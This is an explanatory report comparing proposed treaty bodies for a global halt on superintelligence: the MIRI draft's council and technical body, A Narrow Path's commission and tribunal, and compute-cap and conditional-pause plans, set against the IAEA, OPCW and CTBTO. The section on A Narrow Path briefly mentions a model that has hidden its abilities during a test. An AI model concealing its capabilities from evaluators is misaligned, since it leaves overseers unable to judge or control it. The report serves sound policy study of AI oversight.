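# Treaty Institutions Proposed for a Global Halt on Superintelligence

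## What a halt on superintelligence would need from a treaty organization

A halt on superintelligence is a treaty ban on developing artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and on the steps that lead to it. The ban would last until agreed safety conditions were met. Several groups have written plans for one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted fifteen treaty articles with a commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (the "MIRI draft"). *A Narrow Path*, published a year earlier by authors at the campaign group ControlAI, sets out a plan in three phases. Such plans include international bodies to set the rules, monitor AI development and settle disputes.

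In December 2026, neither such a treaty nor any of the proposed bodies existed. Scher and colleagues write that the political will is missing. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to set up a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, by the following year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). That framework did not yet exist either. Judging the plans therefore means reading drafts and looking at how older treaty bodies have performed.

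### Why every country, and why in phases

The case for a halt rests mainly on the alignment problem. Nobody knows how to ensure that an AI far more capable than people would reliably act in their interests. Scher and colleagues argue that building a superintelligence before solving this problem could plausibly cause human extinction, no matter who builds it. A country that halts alone would stop only its own laboratories, so the risk from laboratories elsewhere would remain.

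Scher and colleagues roughly estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused, with no enforcement elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. These figures describe how far the followers trailed the leaders at the time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far the leaders were from superintelligence. Aguirre (2025) points out in Chapter 8 of his essay *Keep the Future Human* that a developer can generally get around a local ban by moving elsewhere.

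Getting every country to join is a separate problem. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states by rewarding members with access to AI infrastructure and keeping sanctions in reserve for holdouts, but this diplomatic forecast is untested.

Both plans would be carried out in phases. In Phase 0 of *A Narrow Path*, individual countries would immediately adopt laws and institutions that aim to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1 would add international institutions to keep rivalry between states or a rogue project from bringing down the national measures. In Phase 2, with the ban secure, scientists would work out how to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

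The MIRI draft follows a similar path in six stages, but starts with diplomacy between two governments. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration and begin tracking chips at home, then exchange confidential yearly disclosures about their most consequential AI systems, then negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. The treaty would take effect only in stage four, followed by research on the unsolved problems in stage five and the safe introduction of superintelligence in stage six. Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario and think the halt could last decades.

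Both plans end with development starting again. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the ban once alignment research has a years-long record of success, experts agree that the methods work, controls on misuse are strong, and a single globally monitored project is ready to proceed with caution. They leave the exact conditions open. The institutions would therefore need someone to decide whether the conditions had been met, which is a scientific judgement that can't be made by counting chips.

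### What the treaty would count

A modern AI model is a large collection of adjustable numbers, with hundreds of billions to trillions in the leading systems. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. A program runs the model on data, measures how far its output misses the target, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats. Running the finished model to answer questions or do tasks is a separate activity called inference.

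Specialists measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a developer must report a run, get approval for it, or not do it. The MIRI draft requires reporting, approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP, and bans runs above 10²⁴. It also bans further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

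Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI can do than how much computation is used to train it. But no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training, so they propose limiting computation, which an inspector can measure in advance. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals since 2023, also recommends using a compute threshold to trigger oversight.

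A treaty that sets thresholds on training also needs a limit on hardware, because a developer with enough unmonitored chips could ignore the thresholds. The MIRI draft measures hardware in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of an NVIDIA H100, an AI chip that performs 990 trillion operations per second at a standard precision. Under the draft, any set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents is a covered chip cluster and must be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025.

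The number 16 comes from the training thresholds. If the chips use a faster, less precise number format and do useful work half the time, 16 of them perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that rate, someone with a legal, unmonitored set of chips could reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

That calculation will go out of date as algorithmic efficiency improves, meaning that researchers find ways to train an AI to a given level of ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, and the sixteen chips that needed two years would need about a week. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same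 estimate, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. A fixed limit therefore allows more and more capable systems over time unless someone lowers it or research into better methods stops, and the MIRI draft provides for both.

These plans focus on chips because the alternatives would be harder to control. Aguirre points out that software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, while large amounts of computing hardware are scarce, expensive and countable. He compares them to enriched uranium. Developing a leading AI system takes thousands of specialized chips, and very few firms can make them. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them on machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, produces, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. Scher and colleagues estimate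 that TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and add that two or three companies dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips also need. They acknowledge that China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

All this depends on powerful AI continuing to need a lot of computation. Scher and colleagues say that other ways of building AI might need far less, and that the agreement they propose would not be robust if one of those succeeded.

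### The usual parts of a treaty organization

Rules about chips and training runs need people to administer them. Treaties that control dangerous technology have tended to create organizations with much the same structure, and Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention is a clear example.

The largest body is the assembly of all member states, which the Convention calls the Conference of the States Parties. It normally meets once a year, adopts the budget, appoints the head of the staff, elects the council and reviews whether states are complying. It gives the organization its legitimacy but is too large to run it from week to week.

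A governing council does that work between the annual meetings. Under the Convention, the council consists of 41 governments serving two-year terms. It makes the political decisions, supervises the staff, approves arrangements for inspections and considers suspicions that a state is cheating.

The secretariat is the permanent international staff under a director-general, and it includes the inspectors. It collects states' declarations, visits sites and tells the council about doubts it could not resolve with the state concerned. The Convention bars staff from taking instructions from any government. If inspectors answered to their home governments, each state would discount what other states' nationals found.

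The Convention also provides for a scientific advisory board of independent experts who serve in a personal capacity. Their job is to tell the organization when new science changes what it should look for.

Finally, the organization would need a procedure for disputes and suspected violations. The council consults the state in question and can ask it to correct the problem within a set time. If that fails, the council can inform the other members, refer the case to the full assembly and recommend measures. In grave and urgent cases, it takes the matter directly to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Because the organization has no police, enforcement depends on whether governments act on the facts it establishes and reports to them.

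Designers of AI institutions have borrowed heavily from this pattern. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, proposes a political council, a scientific commission, a monitoring agency and a mechanism for settling disputes. It adds a joint laboratory for the riskiest permitted research.

### Three existing organizations

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957 and grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations. The IAEA's *History* describes its mission as promoting peaceful uses of nuclear technology and controlling the technology so that help given through the agency does not serve military ends. The agency has its own founding statute, and the IAEA Bulletin's *Milestones in the History of the IAEA* (2016) calls it an "autonomous organization within the United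 Nations system".

The Chemical Weapons Convention created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to carry out the treaty, including its inspections, and makes every state that joins the treaty a member of the organization. The OPCW, based in The Hague, began work in 1997, when the convention entered into force.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) does not formally exist yet. Its 1996 treaty bans all nuclear explosions but takes effect only after 44 listed states have ratified it, and some have not. In the meantime, an interim Preparatory Commission operates in Vienna. The signatories set it up on 19 November 1996, according to the CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission*, so that the monitoring would be ready when the treaty came into force.

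The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) has still not entered into force. *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (CTBTO, 2026) announced that Tonga had become the 179th state to ratify in July 2026. But the United States, Russia and China are among the nuclear-armed states that refuse, as Lederer (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing America's failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. This is an awkward precedent for a halt on superintelligence, because it shows that nearly the whole world can join a treaty, and a large technical agency can be built, while the few states that matter most stay out. The MIRI draft instead makes the United States and China the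 founding members.

### Where AI differs from nuclear and chemical weapons

An agency that limits the computation used to train AI would have to keep revising its limit to keep it effective, because a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP yields a more capable AI each time the algorithms improve. Arms-control treaties usually limit quantities whose significance doesn't change, such as the size of an explosion. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and Scher and colleagues cite that cap as a precedent for their own thresholds.

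AI development is also mostly private and commercial. Companies own most of the data centers, and the chips that train a dangerous model can also serve ordinary customers. Chemical inspectors deal with private industry too, and the Chemical Weapons Convention reserves council seats for states with large chemical industries, so the difference is one of degree. But AI inspectors would examine the core business of some of the world's most valuable companies, on machines that also hold trade secrets and customers' data. The MIRI draft lets owners keep their chips and use them for permitted work if they accept monitoring.

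The largest difference between a halt and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though a disputed one, is how much harm a single failure could do. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons outside the treaty, and it survived. Scher and colleagues think a halt could not tolerate such exceptions. They rate a single superintelligence, built by one country outside the agreement, as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange, with no chance to recover afterwards. On that view, an agency that caught most violations but caught the rest late would have failed. Experts are divided on the danger. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, while the majority put the chance lower. Someone in that majority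 could reasonably accept a less intrusive agency that would miss some violations.

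## The bodies that halt plans would create

How intrusive an agency has to be depends on what its treaty stops. A full halt requires the most intrusive agency because it covers research as well as training, so inspectors have to watch researchers as well as chips. A compute cap bans only training runs above a set amount of computation. A conditional pause lets companies keep developing AI until somebody with the authority to stop them finds the risk too high. It requires less inspection than a full halt but relies much more on the judgment of whoever makes that finding.

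### A commission and a tribunal

*A Narrow Path*, a plan for a full halt, would set up its international bodies in Phase 1. An International AI Safety Commission would oversee the common rules, and a tribunal would hear disputes about them. Member states would run a joint laboratory, GUARD, for advanced research that they no longer allowed elsewhere.

The commission would take over rules that countries had already adopted in Phase 0, some of which are hard to apply. One of the plan's safety conditions forbids AIs from improving other AIs. The plan limits this rule to "found systems", which a program finds by mathematical optimization rather than people writing the code. This exempts most ordinary software, but the rule would still cover nearly every useful AI in use, because language models are trained by this kind of optimization. Someone would have to decide, case by case, how much help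 from an AI counts as one AI improving another, and an international commission is the natural body to do this if countries are to interpret the rule the same way.

Phase 0 leaves much of the daily work to national regulators and companies. For example, the developer of a dangerous model, or the company that rents out the computing power, would operate its kill switch, apparently as a stopgap until chips carry built-in controls. Using the switch would cost these firms money, so they could be slow to do it. A government that finds the rules inconvenient can pressure its own regulator, which might start by overlooking one under-reported training run and later accept a test in which a model has hidden its abilities. Officials in the same government are badly placed to object, but an outside commission could, as long as it saw the original data and not just the regulator's summary.

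### A council and a technical body

The MIRI draft also proposes a full halt, but Scher and colleagues give it only two organs, an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body (CTB). The coalition consists of all the states that have joined and offers them a forum for consultation, but the draft lists no assembly, court or scientific board among its organs. The structure is smaller than the Chemical Weapons Convention's and gives its council more power. The council adopts the budget and appoints the head of the staff, decisions the Convention leaves to all its members.

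The council would start with two members, the United States and China. It would set overall policy, appoint and, if necessary, remove the director-general, and approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Each member could also veto the CTB's decisions. Scher and colleagues say the council imitates the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the resemblance is loose because that board has 35 member states.

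The CTB is the secretariat and the monitoring agency in one. Its director-general would begin with seven technical divisions and could create or disband them. Article III of the draft gives only their names, but the jobs that other articles assign to the CTB suggest what each would do:

- Chip Tracking and Manufacturing Safeguards would keep the registers of covered chip clusters that governments file, follow new chips from the factory, approve transfers and certify the destruction of old chips.
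- Chip Use Verification Safeguards would work out what the monitored chips are doing, starting with whether they are training a new AI or running an existing one.
- Research Controls would watch the boundary of banned research, a field in which only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute.
- Information Consolidation would presumably combine reports from inspectors, whistleblowers and national intelligence services.
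- Technical Reviews would presumably examine the code and data that governments submit before a large training run.
- Administration and Finance would run the organization.
- Legal and Compliance would deal with the law of the agreement and members' observance of it.

If a company in a member state wants to train a model with 10²³ FLOP, which is above the reporting threshold but below the ban, its government reports the run to the CTB in advance and gives CTB staff supervised access to the training code and data. The CTB can refuse the run if that access is too poor. Inspectors representing the United States and China then check at the facility that the code uses only techniques on a list the CTB maintains. Training can start once both countries' inspectors approve it in writing. During the run, the CTB can ask for copies of the half-trained model and order a pause if its abilities look worrying.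 If the company ignores the order, its government must stop the run, because the draft obliges each member to prevent banned training on its territory. If the government fails, other members can respond with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and ultimately by disrupting the project themselves.

In this example, the CTB writes the list, inspectors from two governments apply it, and the company's own government has to enforce it. Scher and colleagues deliberately centralize only what they think must be central, such as maintaining and clarifying the limits. They expect Washington and Beijing to keep separately verifying compliance by their own means. Their precedents are the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, which left verification to the parties rather than an international agency. Neither superpower would have to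 rely on the CTB's findings or give up intelligence work it already does.

Other members would benefit less from this arrangement. The draft directs the CTB to share information about declared training runs with the United States and China for their own checks, and gives only those two countries' inspectors the right to approve a run. A state without spy satellites or a large intelligence service would depend on what the CTB and the two superpowers chose to tell it. The superpowers might accept the draft because of this advantage, but the imbalance is a weakness in an agreement that needs nearly every country to join.

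An earlier MIRI proposal, Scher's (2025) talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, was given three months before the draft appeared. Its published summary describes one international body that would monitor AI development, enforce the bans on large-scale training and restrict research, whereas the draft leaves most of the enforcement to states. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a preamble that matches the MIRI draft almost word for word, so the two are better read as versions of one proposal than as independent support for it.

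### A cap first and an agency later

An earlier and much shorter plan, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), proposed a ban on developing any AI system with more than an agreed amount of computation. The treaty would not create an agency to enforce the cap at the start, but member states would promise to negotiate one later. They would also prepare and test emergency response plans, open new channels of communication, protect whistleblowers and commit themselves to avoiding an AI arms race.

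Governments could probably agree on such a text faster than on fifteen articles and their annexes, and a single number leaves little room for rival interpretations. But until the agency existed, each state would have to rely on its own intelligence services and occasional whistleblowers to learn whether rivals were keeping to the cap, and a state that suspected cheating would have no neutral body to ask. Nuclear diplomacy has more than once set up monitoring before the treaty took effect. The IAEA was thirteen years old when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and test-ban monitoring already operates although the test-ban treaty is not yet in force. An agency to track chips could likewise open before any ban, and the MIRI draft's staged plan moves in that direction by having the United States and China track chips at home first.

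### Safety institutes as the judges

*International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends a treaty establishing a conditional pause. Above a compute threshold, developers would face audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The paper's announcement, *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, includes loss of control over AI among those risks. Several governments already have such institutes, so this plan would require fewer new bodies than the others.

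*There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, an essay in favour of the same treaty, argues for using these institutes because they are public and so independent of the mostly private companies that build AI. It concedes that "how close is too close" to losing control is a difficult question, but argues that somebody will have to answer it and that the institutes are in the best position to do so. It also suggests that a company could go on developing a general AI if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control of the model was below, say, 0.002 percent per year (one in 50,000), the level it gives as accepted for nuclear reactors.

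The case for a full halt over a conditional pause depends on whether anyone could tell in time that the condition for pausing had been met. Scher and colleagues think not, arguing that a plan to wait could stop development too late because a model's abilities are so hard to predict. They add that once a developer has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm, governments would have to not only stop further training but also control how people run the model, which would require more invasive monitoring.

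The treaty's effect depends heavily on who carries the burden of proof. Engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts they understand. A neural network has no comparable set of understood parts, and Scher and colleagues write that nobody can say with certainty how a model would act in situations unlike its training. If developers had to prove a risk below one in 50,000, it might be a long time before any of them could, and the conditional pause would become a halt. If the institutes had to prove that the risk was too high, development would continue while nobody knew how high it was.

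A public institute may be independent of the companies, but it still answers to a minister, and a government that believes it is in a race may not want its own institute to call a stop. A network of institutes helps if those abroad can examine the same model and order a pause that binds the developer's country. If each institute has authority only at home, the network adds little beyond shared expertise.

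### Systems that go beyond a halt

Two other proposals make stopping dangerous AI one part of a general system for governing the technology. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes the most bodies: a council, a scientific commission, an agency, an adjudication mechanism and a joint laboratory. The agency would set standards and monitor whether countries carried them out. The plan would build on existing bodies where possible.

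These bodies' powers over a project would depend on its level of risk. Low-risk AI would need no international regulation. For higher-risk AI, countries would coordinate their regulation and licensing using common safety standards. Developers could build and run very high-risk AI only inside the joint laboratory. AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity would be prohibited until sufficient safety measures existed. This top level is a conditional halt, and most of the system's everyday work would happen at the levels below it. The system's weak point is classifying projects, because a company would have a strong incentive to argue that its project belonged one level lower, and there may be little evidence before training to prove it wrong.

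The other proposal, *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* (2026), relies on controlling computing hardware. It calls for an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR). Both the organization and every participating nation could monitor and halt dangerous AI development anywhere in the world. Most of the computing power for leading AI systems would move into a small number of monitored facilities. Methods for stopping a project would range from off switches that members operate collectively to intervention by a single state in an extreme case. The plan builds on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rival states deter each other from seizing a decisive lead in AI by threatening to sabotage any attempt.

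The IOCCR's early decision-making would borrow from the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, in which six countries gave a joint High Authority binding powers over two of their main industries. The precedent is encouraging in one way, because those countries had just fought a war with each other. But the same treaty also created a council of ministers, an assembly and a court to check the High Authority.

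The newest of these proposals comes from two legal scholars, Martin and Kelly (2026). *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* argues that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* holds that outsiders can verify and independently audit limits on how companies develop and release such AI. This supervised restraint is closer to the conditional treaty than to MIRI's ban. Audits of the development process would also let inspectors check things that FLOP counts leave out, such as whether a company followed its own safety procedures before a release.

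### Who would do what

The table lists five functions and the bodies that would carry them out. A dash means that a plan's outline does not assign the function to a named body.

| Plan | Sets the rules | Monitors | Inspects | Judges | Enforces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *A Narrow Path* (full halt) | International AI Safety Commission | National regulators, under international oversight | — | Tribunal | National governments |
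| Scher and colleagues (full halt) | CTB, subject to the Executive Council | Member states, coordinated by the CTB | US and Chinese inspectors; CTB staff | A dispute process among members | Member states |
| Miotti (compute cap) | The treaty itself | Member states at first | — | — | An agency still to be negotiated |
| *International Agreements on AI Safety* (conditional pause) | The treaty's compute threshold | Network of AI safety institutes | The same network, through audits | The same network decides when risk is unacceptable | The same network orders the pause |
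| *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (ban on the riskiest level only) | Council; agency for standards | Agency | — | Adjudication mechanism | — |
| *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* (central control of computing, with power to halt) | IOCCR | IOCCR and every member state | — | — | IOCCR and every member state |

### One body or several

The main choice in all these designs is how many of the five functions to assign to the same institutions. The conditional treaty assigns nearly all of them to the safety institutes. *A Narrow Path* and the framework convention have a separate body handle disputes. The MIRI draft gives rule-making and technical review to the CTB, while the states keep much of the verification and nearly all the enforcement.

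Speed is the best reason to combine rule-making with monitoring. CTB staff who review medium-sized training runs would be among the first to see that a given amount of computation now produces a more capable AI. Scher and colleagues want them to use that knowledge to adjust the limits. In an emergency, the director-general could change the limits immediately, and the council would decide afterwards whether to keep the change. If a separate organization set the limits, the monitors would first have to write up their findings, hand over evidence full of trade secrets and persuade people who had not seen the run. With algorithms improving threefold a year, a six-month delay would give developers about 1.7 times as much effective computation under the old limit. The framework convention's agency, which both sets standards and monitors compliance, would have the same advantage.

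The objection is that the CTB would hold great power over a very valuable industry. It would maintain the list of permitted techniques, and it could order a pause to a single run or a whole class of runs. It could also grant exemptions, even for runs above the ban threshold, for purposes such as safety evaluations and medical technology. Under Article II of the draft, if a project breaks the limits without the CTB's explicit authorization, other members may presume that it aims to create superintelligence. This presumption makes sense because intent is hard to prove and a developer can always claim to be building something harmless. But it also means that a refusal from the CTB could lead other members to suspect a company's medical research of being an attempt at superintelligence.

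Vetoes in the Executive Council are supposed to guard against abuse of these powers, and they would probably protect the United States and China well enough. A smaller member whose company had lost an exemption could use the draft's dispute process, but it would have no vote in either organ unless it had won a seat on the council. The separate tribunal in *A Narrow Path* looks better. The agency that accuses a state shouldn't also decide whether the accusation is true, and governments wary of both superpowers would find it easier to join in sanctions after a ruling from judges. But hearings take time, and a training run can finish before they end. It would be sensible to let the technical body order a temporary stop and have the tribunal rule on it later, as a judge can issue an injunction before a trial.

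States have controlled weapons both through several treaties and through a single one. The rules on nuclear weapons are spread over several treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains the promise not to acquire them, the IAEA inspects under its own statute and separate agreements with individual countries, and the superpowers negotiated their reductions between themselves. A single convention bans chemical weapons and creates the organization that checks compliance. Scher and colleagues put everything into one text for illustration, but they expect different agreements would cover different parts in practice.

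Putting the ban and its inspectorate in separate treaties limits the damage when one of them fails. When the INF Treaty collapsed in 2019, IAEA inspectors carried on with their work. But separate treaties also let states join the inspectorate without accepting the ban, as India, Pakistan and Israel have done by belonging to the IAEA but not the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this gap because states become members of its inspectorate automatically by joining the ban. If a halt can't allow exceptions, the chemical model is safer to copy, at least for tying the ban to its inspectorate.

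*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes a more gradual approach and spreads the work even further, across four institutions: the three in its title and a US-led partnership between allied governments and companies. It is not a plan for a halt. Developers would report training runs larger than any carried out by then, a threshold the paper put at 10²⁶ FLOP, and have them tested. That threshold is a hundred times the level at which the MIRI draft bans training altogether. The approach is attractive because governments can start on each institution when they are ready, but the paper accepts that building all of them could take years or decades. For someone who expects superintelligence within a few years, that is too slow to substitute for a halt, though the institutions might still be useful foundations for one.

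The IOCCR proposal gives many actors the power to halt dangerous work, so that neither the organization nor any one state could easily protect a secret project of its own or use the concentrated chips to dominate everyone else. This is a serious answer to the fear that a global AI authority might become a tyranny. But each additional actor with that power increases the risk of a mistaken or malicious shutdown. Ordinary businesses would rely on the same facilities, so a government could use a shutdown as a weapon in a trade dispute. The vetoes in the MIRI draft carry the opposite risk, because one reluctant member can keep the council from acting. Which error is worse depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Readers who put the chance at 10 percent will tolerate many more false alarms than those who put it far lower.

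Building AI is the function least compatible with the others. An early plan for a joint laboratory, *Taking control* (2023), proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium where scientists from all signatory countries would do the most advanced research on controlling powerful AI. The consortium would also set up the emergency system through which world leaders could halt AI development elsewhere. Such a laboratory would benefit scientists by giving them work that a ban might otherwise end, and governments by giving them a share in the results. Miotti's treaty, published a month later, left the consortium out.

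Omitting an international laboratory is defensible. The argument for a compute cap is that nobody knows how to build these systems safely, which applies equally to an international laboratory and a private company. A body that ran the laboratory and also enforced the limits on everyone else would have to decide when its own project had gone too far, after years of investing money and reputations in it. The United States had a milder version of this problem with its Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate agency. The MIRI draft mentions a shared development project only among the possible conditions for ending the halt. Governments that want a laboratory sooner would do better to place it under the same inspectors as everyone else, with a director who has no say over the limits.

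## Who sits on the governing council and who can veto

The inspectors and the director-general who sends them out answer to a governing council, so the council's membership and voting rules determine who can stop the organization from acting. The MIRI draft gives that power to two governments, while the older treaty bodies spread it across dozens.

### How councils decide

Most councils vote by majority, but they count majorities differently. Under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, only yes and no votes count, and a tied proposal fails. With all 35 governors present, a proposal could pass with 12 votes for, 11 against and 12 abstentions. A quorum of two-thirds of the board's members must be present for a vote to be valid. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stricter rule for decisions on matters of substance, which need yes votes from two-thirds of all 41 council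 members, or 28 votes. Abstaining or staying away therefore has the same effect as voting no.

Consensus means that no member objects. Unanimity is slightly stricter because every member has to vote yes, while under consensus a government can let a decision it dislikes pass by staying silent. A veto is one member's right to stop a decision that the others support, so a consensus rule in effect gives every member a veto.

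A veto can support a halt by blocking AI development, or undermine it by blocking an order to stop. Under the MIRI draft, China can keep an American company from starting a training run of 10²³ FLOP, because both Chinese and American inspectors have to approve it. If both approve, the CTB, the draft's technical body, could still order a pause halfway through the run. As Article III is written, the United States could then veto the pause, and training would continue.

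A treaty could give a government a seat on the council without a veto. According to the OPCW's *Executive Council* page, for example, stopping a challenge inspection takes a three-quarters majority of the council, so no single government can shield a site.

### The two-member council in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues require consensus for every "proactive" decision of the council, so either of its first two members, the United States and China, can block a proposal. These decisions cover overall policy, the budget and the choice of director-general, who serves a four-year term and can serve one more. With two members, majority, consensus and unanimous voting are nearly the same. The choice between them starts to matter when a third state joins, because consensus gives that state a veto too.

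Recalling the director-general is presumably a proactive decision too, so either government could block the removal of someone the other no longer trusted. Article III sets no quorum and has no procedure for filling the post if Washington and Beijing can't agree on a candidate.

Each member's veto over the CTB is separate from the consensus rule. Article III sets no deadline for using it and doesn't require a government to give reasons. The council may delegate powers to the CTB, subject to the same veto. Delegation still makes some difference, because a delegated decision takes effect unless a government vetoes it, while a proposal that needs consensus fails if one government doesn't agree. Governments would sometimes rather let a measure pass than be seen blocking it.

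Other states could join the council's debates and see the sensitive information they needed to take part, but only by invitation and without a vote. Scher and colleagues expect the council to admit further states that have significant power or particular leverage over AI, and they leave the choice to negotiation. MIRI's May 2026 summary, however, describes the council as consisting of the United States and China "initially and perhaps ultimately".

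This differs sharply from the treaty text published alongside *If Anyone Builds It*, an earlier version of the same proposal. There, an assembly of all member states, with one vote each, would set overall policy and elect ten of the fifteen council members by region. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold the other seats but have no veto. Most council decisions would need a simple majority, so eight states could outvote the United States and China together. Appointing or recalling a director-general would take two-thirds. Scher and colleagues explain their choice by citing "underlying geopolitical realities" and the flexibility an agreement gains when few parties have to consent to changes.

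### Four older councils

Under the IAEA's Statute, the outgoing Board of Governors each year designates the ten member states most advanced in atomic technology. If any of eight regions has no member among the ten, the board also designates the most advanced member from that region. The General Conference, in which every member state sits, elects another 22 for two-year terms. The board has 35 members in total. Wikipedia's *Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency* lists 13 designated and 22 elected members for 2019–20. No member has a veto, and a simple majority decides most questions. The budget, the appointment of the director-general, changes to the board's own rules and the early reopening of a settled question require a two-thirds majority.

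The OPCW divides its 41 council seats by region: ten for Western Europe and like-minded states elsewhere, nine each for Africa and Asia, seven for Latin America and the Caribbean, five for Eastern Europe, and one that rotates between Asia and Latin America. Sixteen of these seats should "as a rule" go to the countries with the most significant chemical industries in their regions.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for a council of 51 members, chosen from six regions, which would decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of all its members. The council has never met because the treaty is not in force. The treaty's full assembly would try for consensus before deciding a contested matter. According to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, the assembly's president must delay the vote for 24 hours and use the time to seek agreement, after which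 a two-thirds majority of those voting decides. The assembly of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons works the same way.

A substantive decision of the UN Security Council needs at least nine of fifteen votes, and none of the permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) may vote against it. *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), by the research group Forethought, attributes both requirements to bargaining in which the permanent members demanded the veto and everyone else demanded the nine-vote minimum.

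The table shows what these rules require for an ordinary decision of substance when every member votes.

| Council | Members | Assured seats | Votes to pass | Fewest states that can block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI draft | 2 at first | United States, China | 2 | 1 |
| *If Anyone Builds It* treaty | 15 | Five permanent members of the Security Council | 8 | 8 |
| IAEA Board | 35 | None by name; the most advanced in nuclear technology | 18 | 18 |
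| OPCW council | 41 | None by name | 28 | 14 |
| CTBT council | 51 | None by name | 34 | 18 |
| UN Security Council | 15 | Five permanent members | 9, with no permanent member against | 1 permanent member, or any 7 |

### The argument for only two members

The case for the two-state council has three premises. The United States and China have most of the capability to build superintelligence, so a halt needs both. Neither will accept a system in which other states can outvote it on its own security. A small council also decides faster, which matters when the technology advances quickly.

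The claim about capability is true of the companies that train the leading models. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the next developer trailed by a couple of years. The claim is less true of the supply chain, which also runs through Taiwan and the Netherlands. The ranking may also change during the halt, which might last decades. Drawing on the IAEA's archives, Mayhew (2026) recounts in *A Long and Tiresome Journey* that when the agency's first board met in 1957, its five most advanced members were Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. China tested a nuclear weapon in 1964 and joined the agency in 1984, but its designated seat required an amendment that took effect only in 1990.

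The IAEA's way of designating members allows the list to change as technology advances, and a country that overtook the others would have a claim to designation under the Statute. In practice the list has barely changed, and during negotiations around 1970 an American delegate called the designated states "11 de facto permanent members". Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, a new AI power would need the consent of both incumbents, each of which would be giving a veto to a competitor.

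Whether great powers accept being outvoted depends on the subject. The Soviet Union belonged to the IAEA from the beginning and repeatedly lost votes there. In 1961 it complained of an "automatic voting majority" of Western powers and their allies, and wanted the seats shared equally between socialist, capitalist and neutral countries, but did not get this. In 1970 the General Conference approved a Western-backed expansion of the board over a Soviet-aligned plan, by 54 votes to 9. The Soviet Union stayed, and had little reason to leave, because the agency had no authority over its warheads. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stronger evidence that great powers will accept being outvoted, since the United States, Russia and China all gave up an entire class of weapons under a council that could outvote them.

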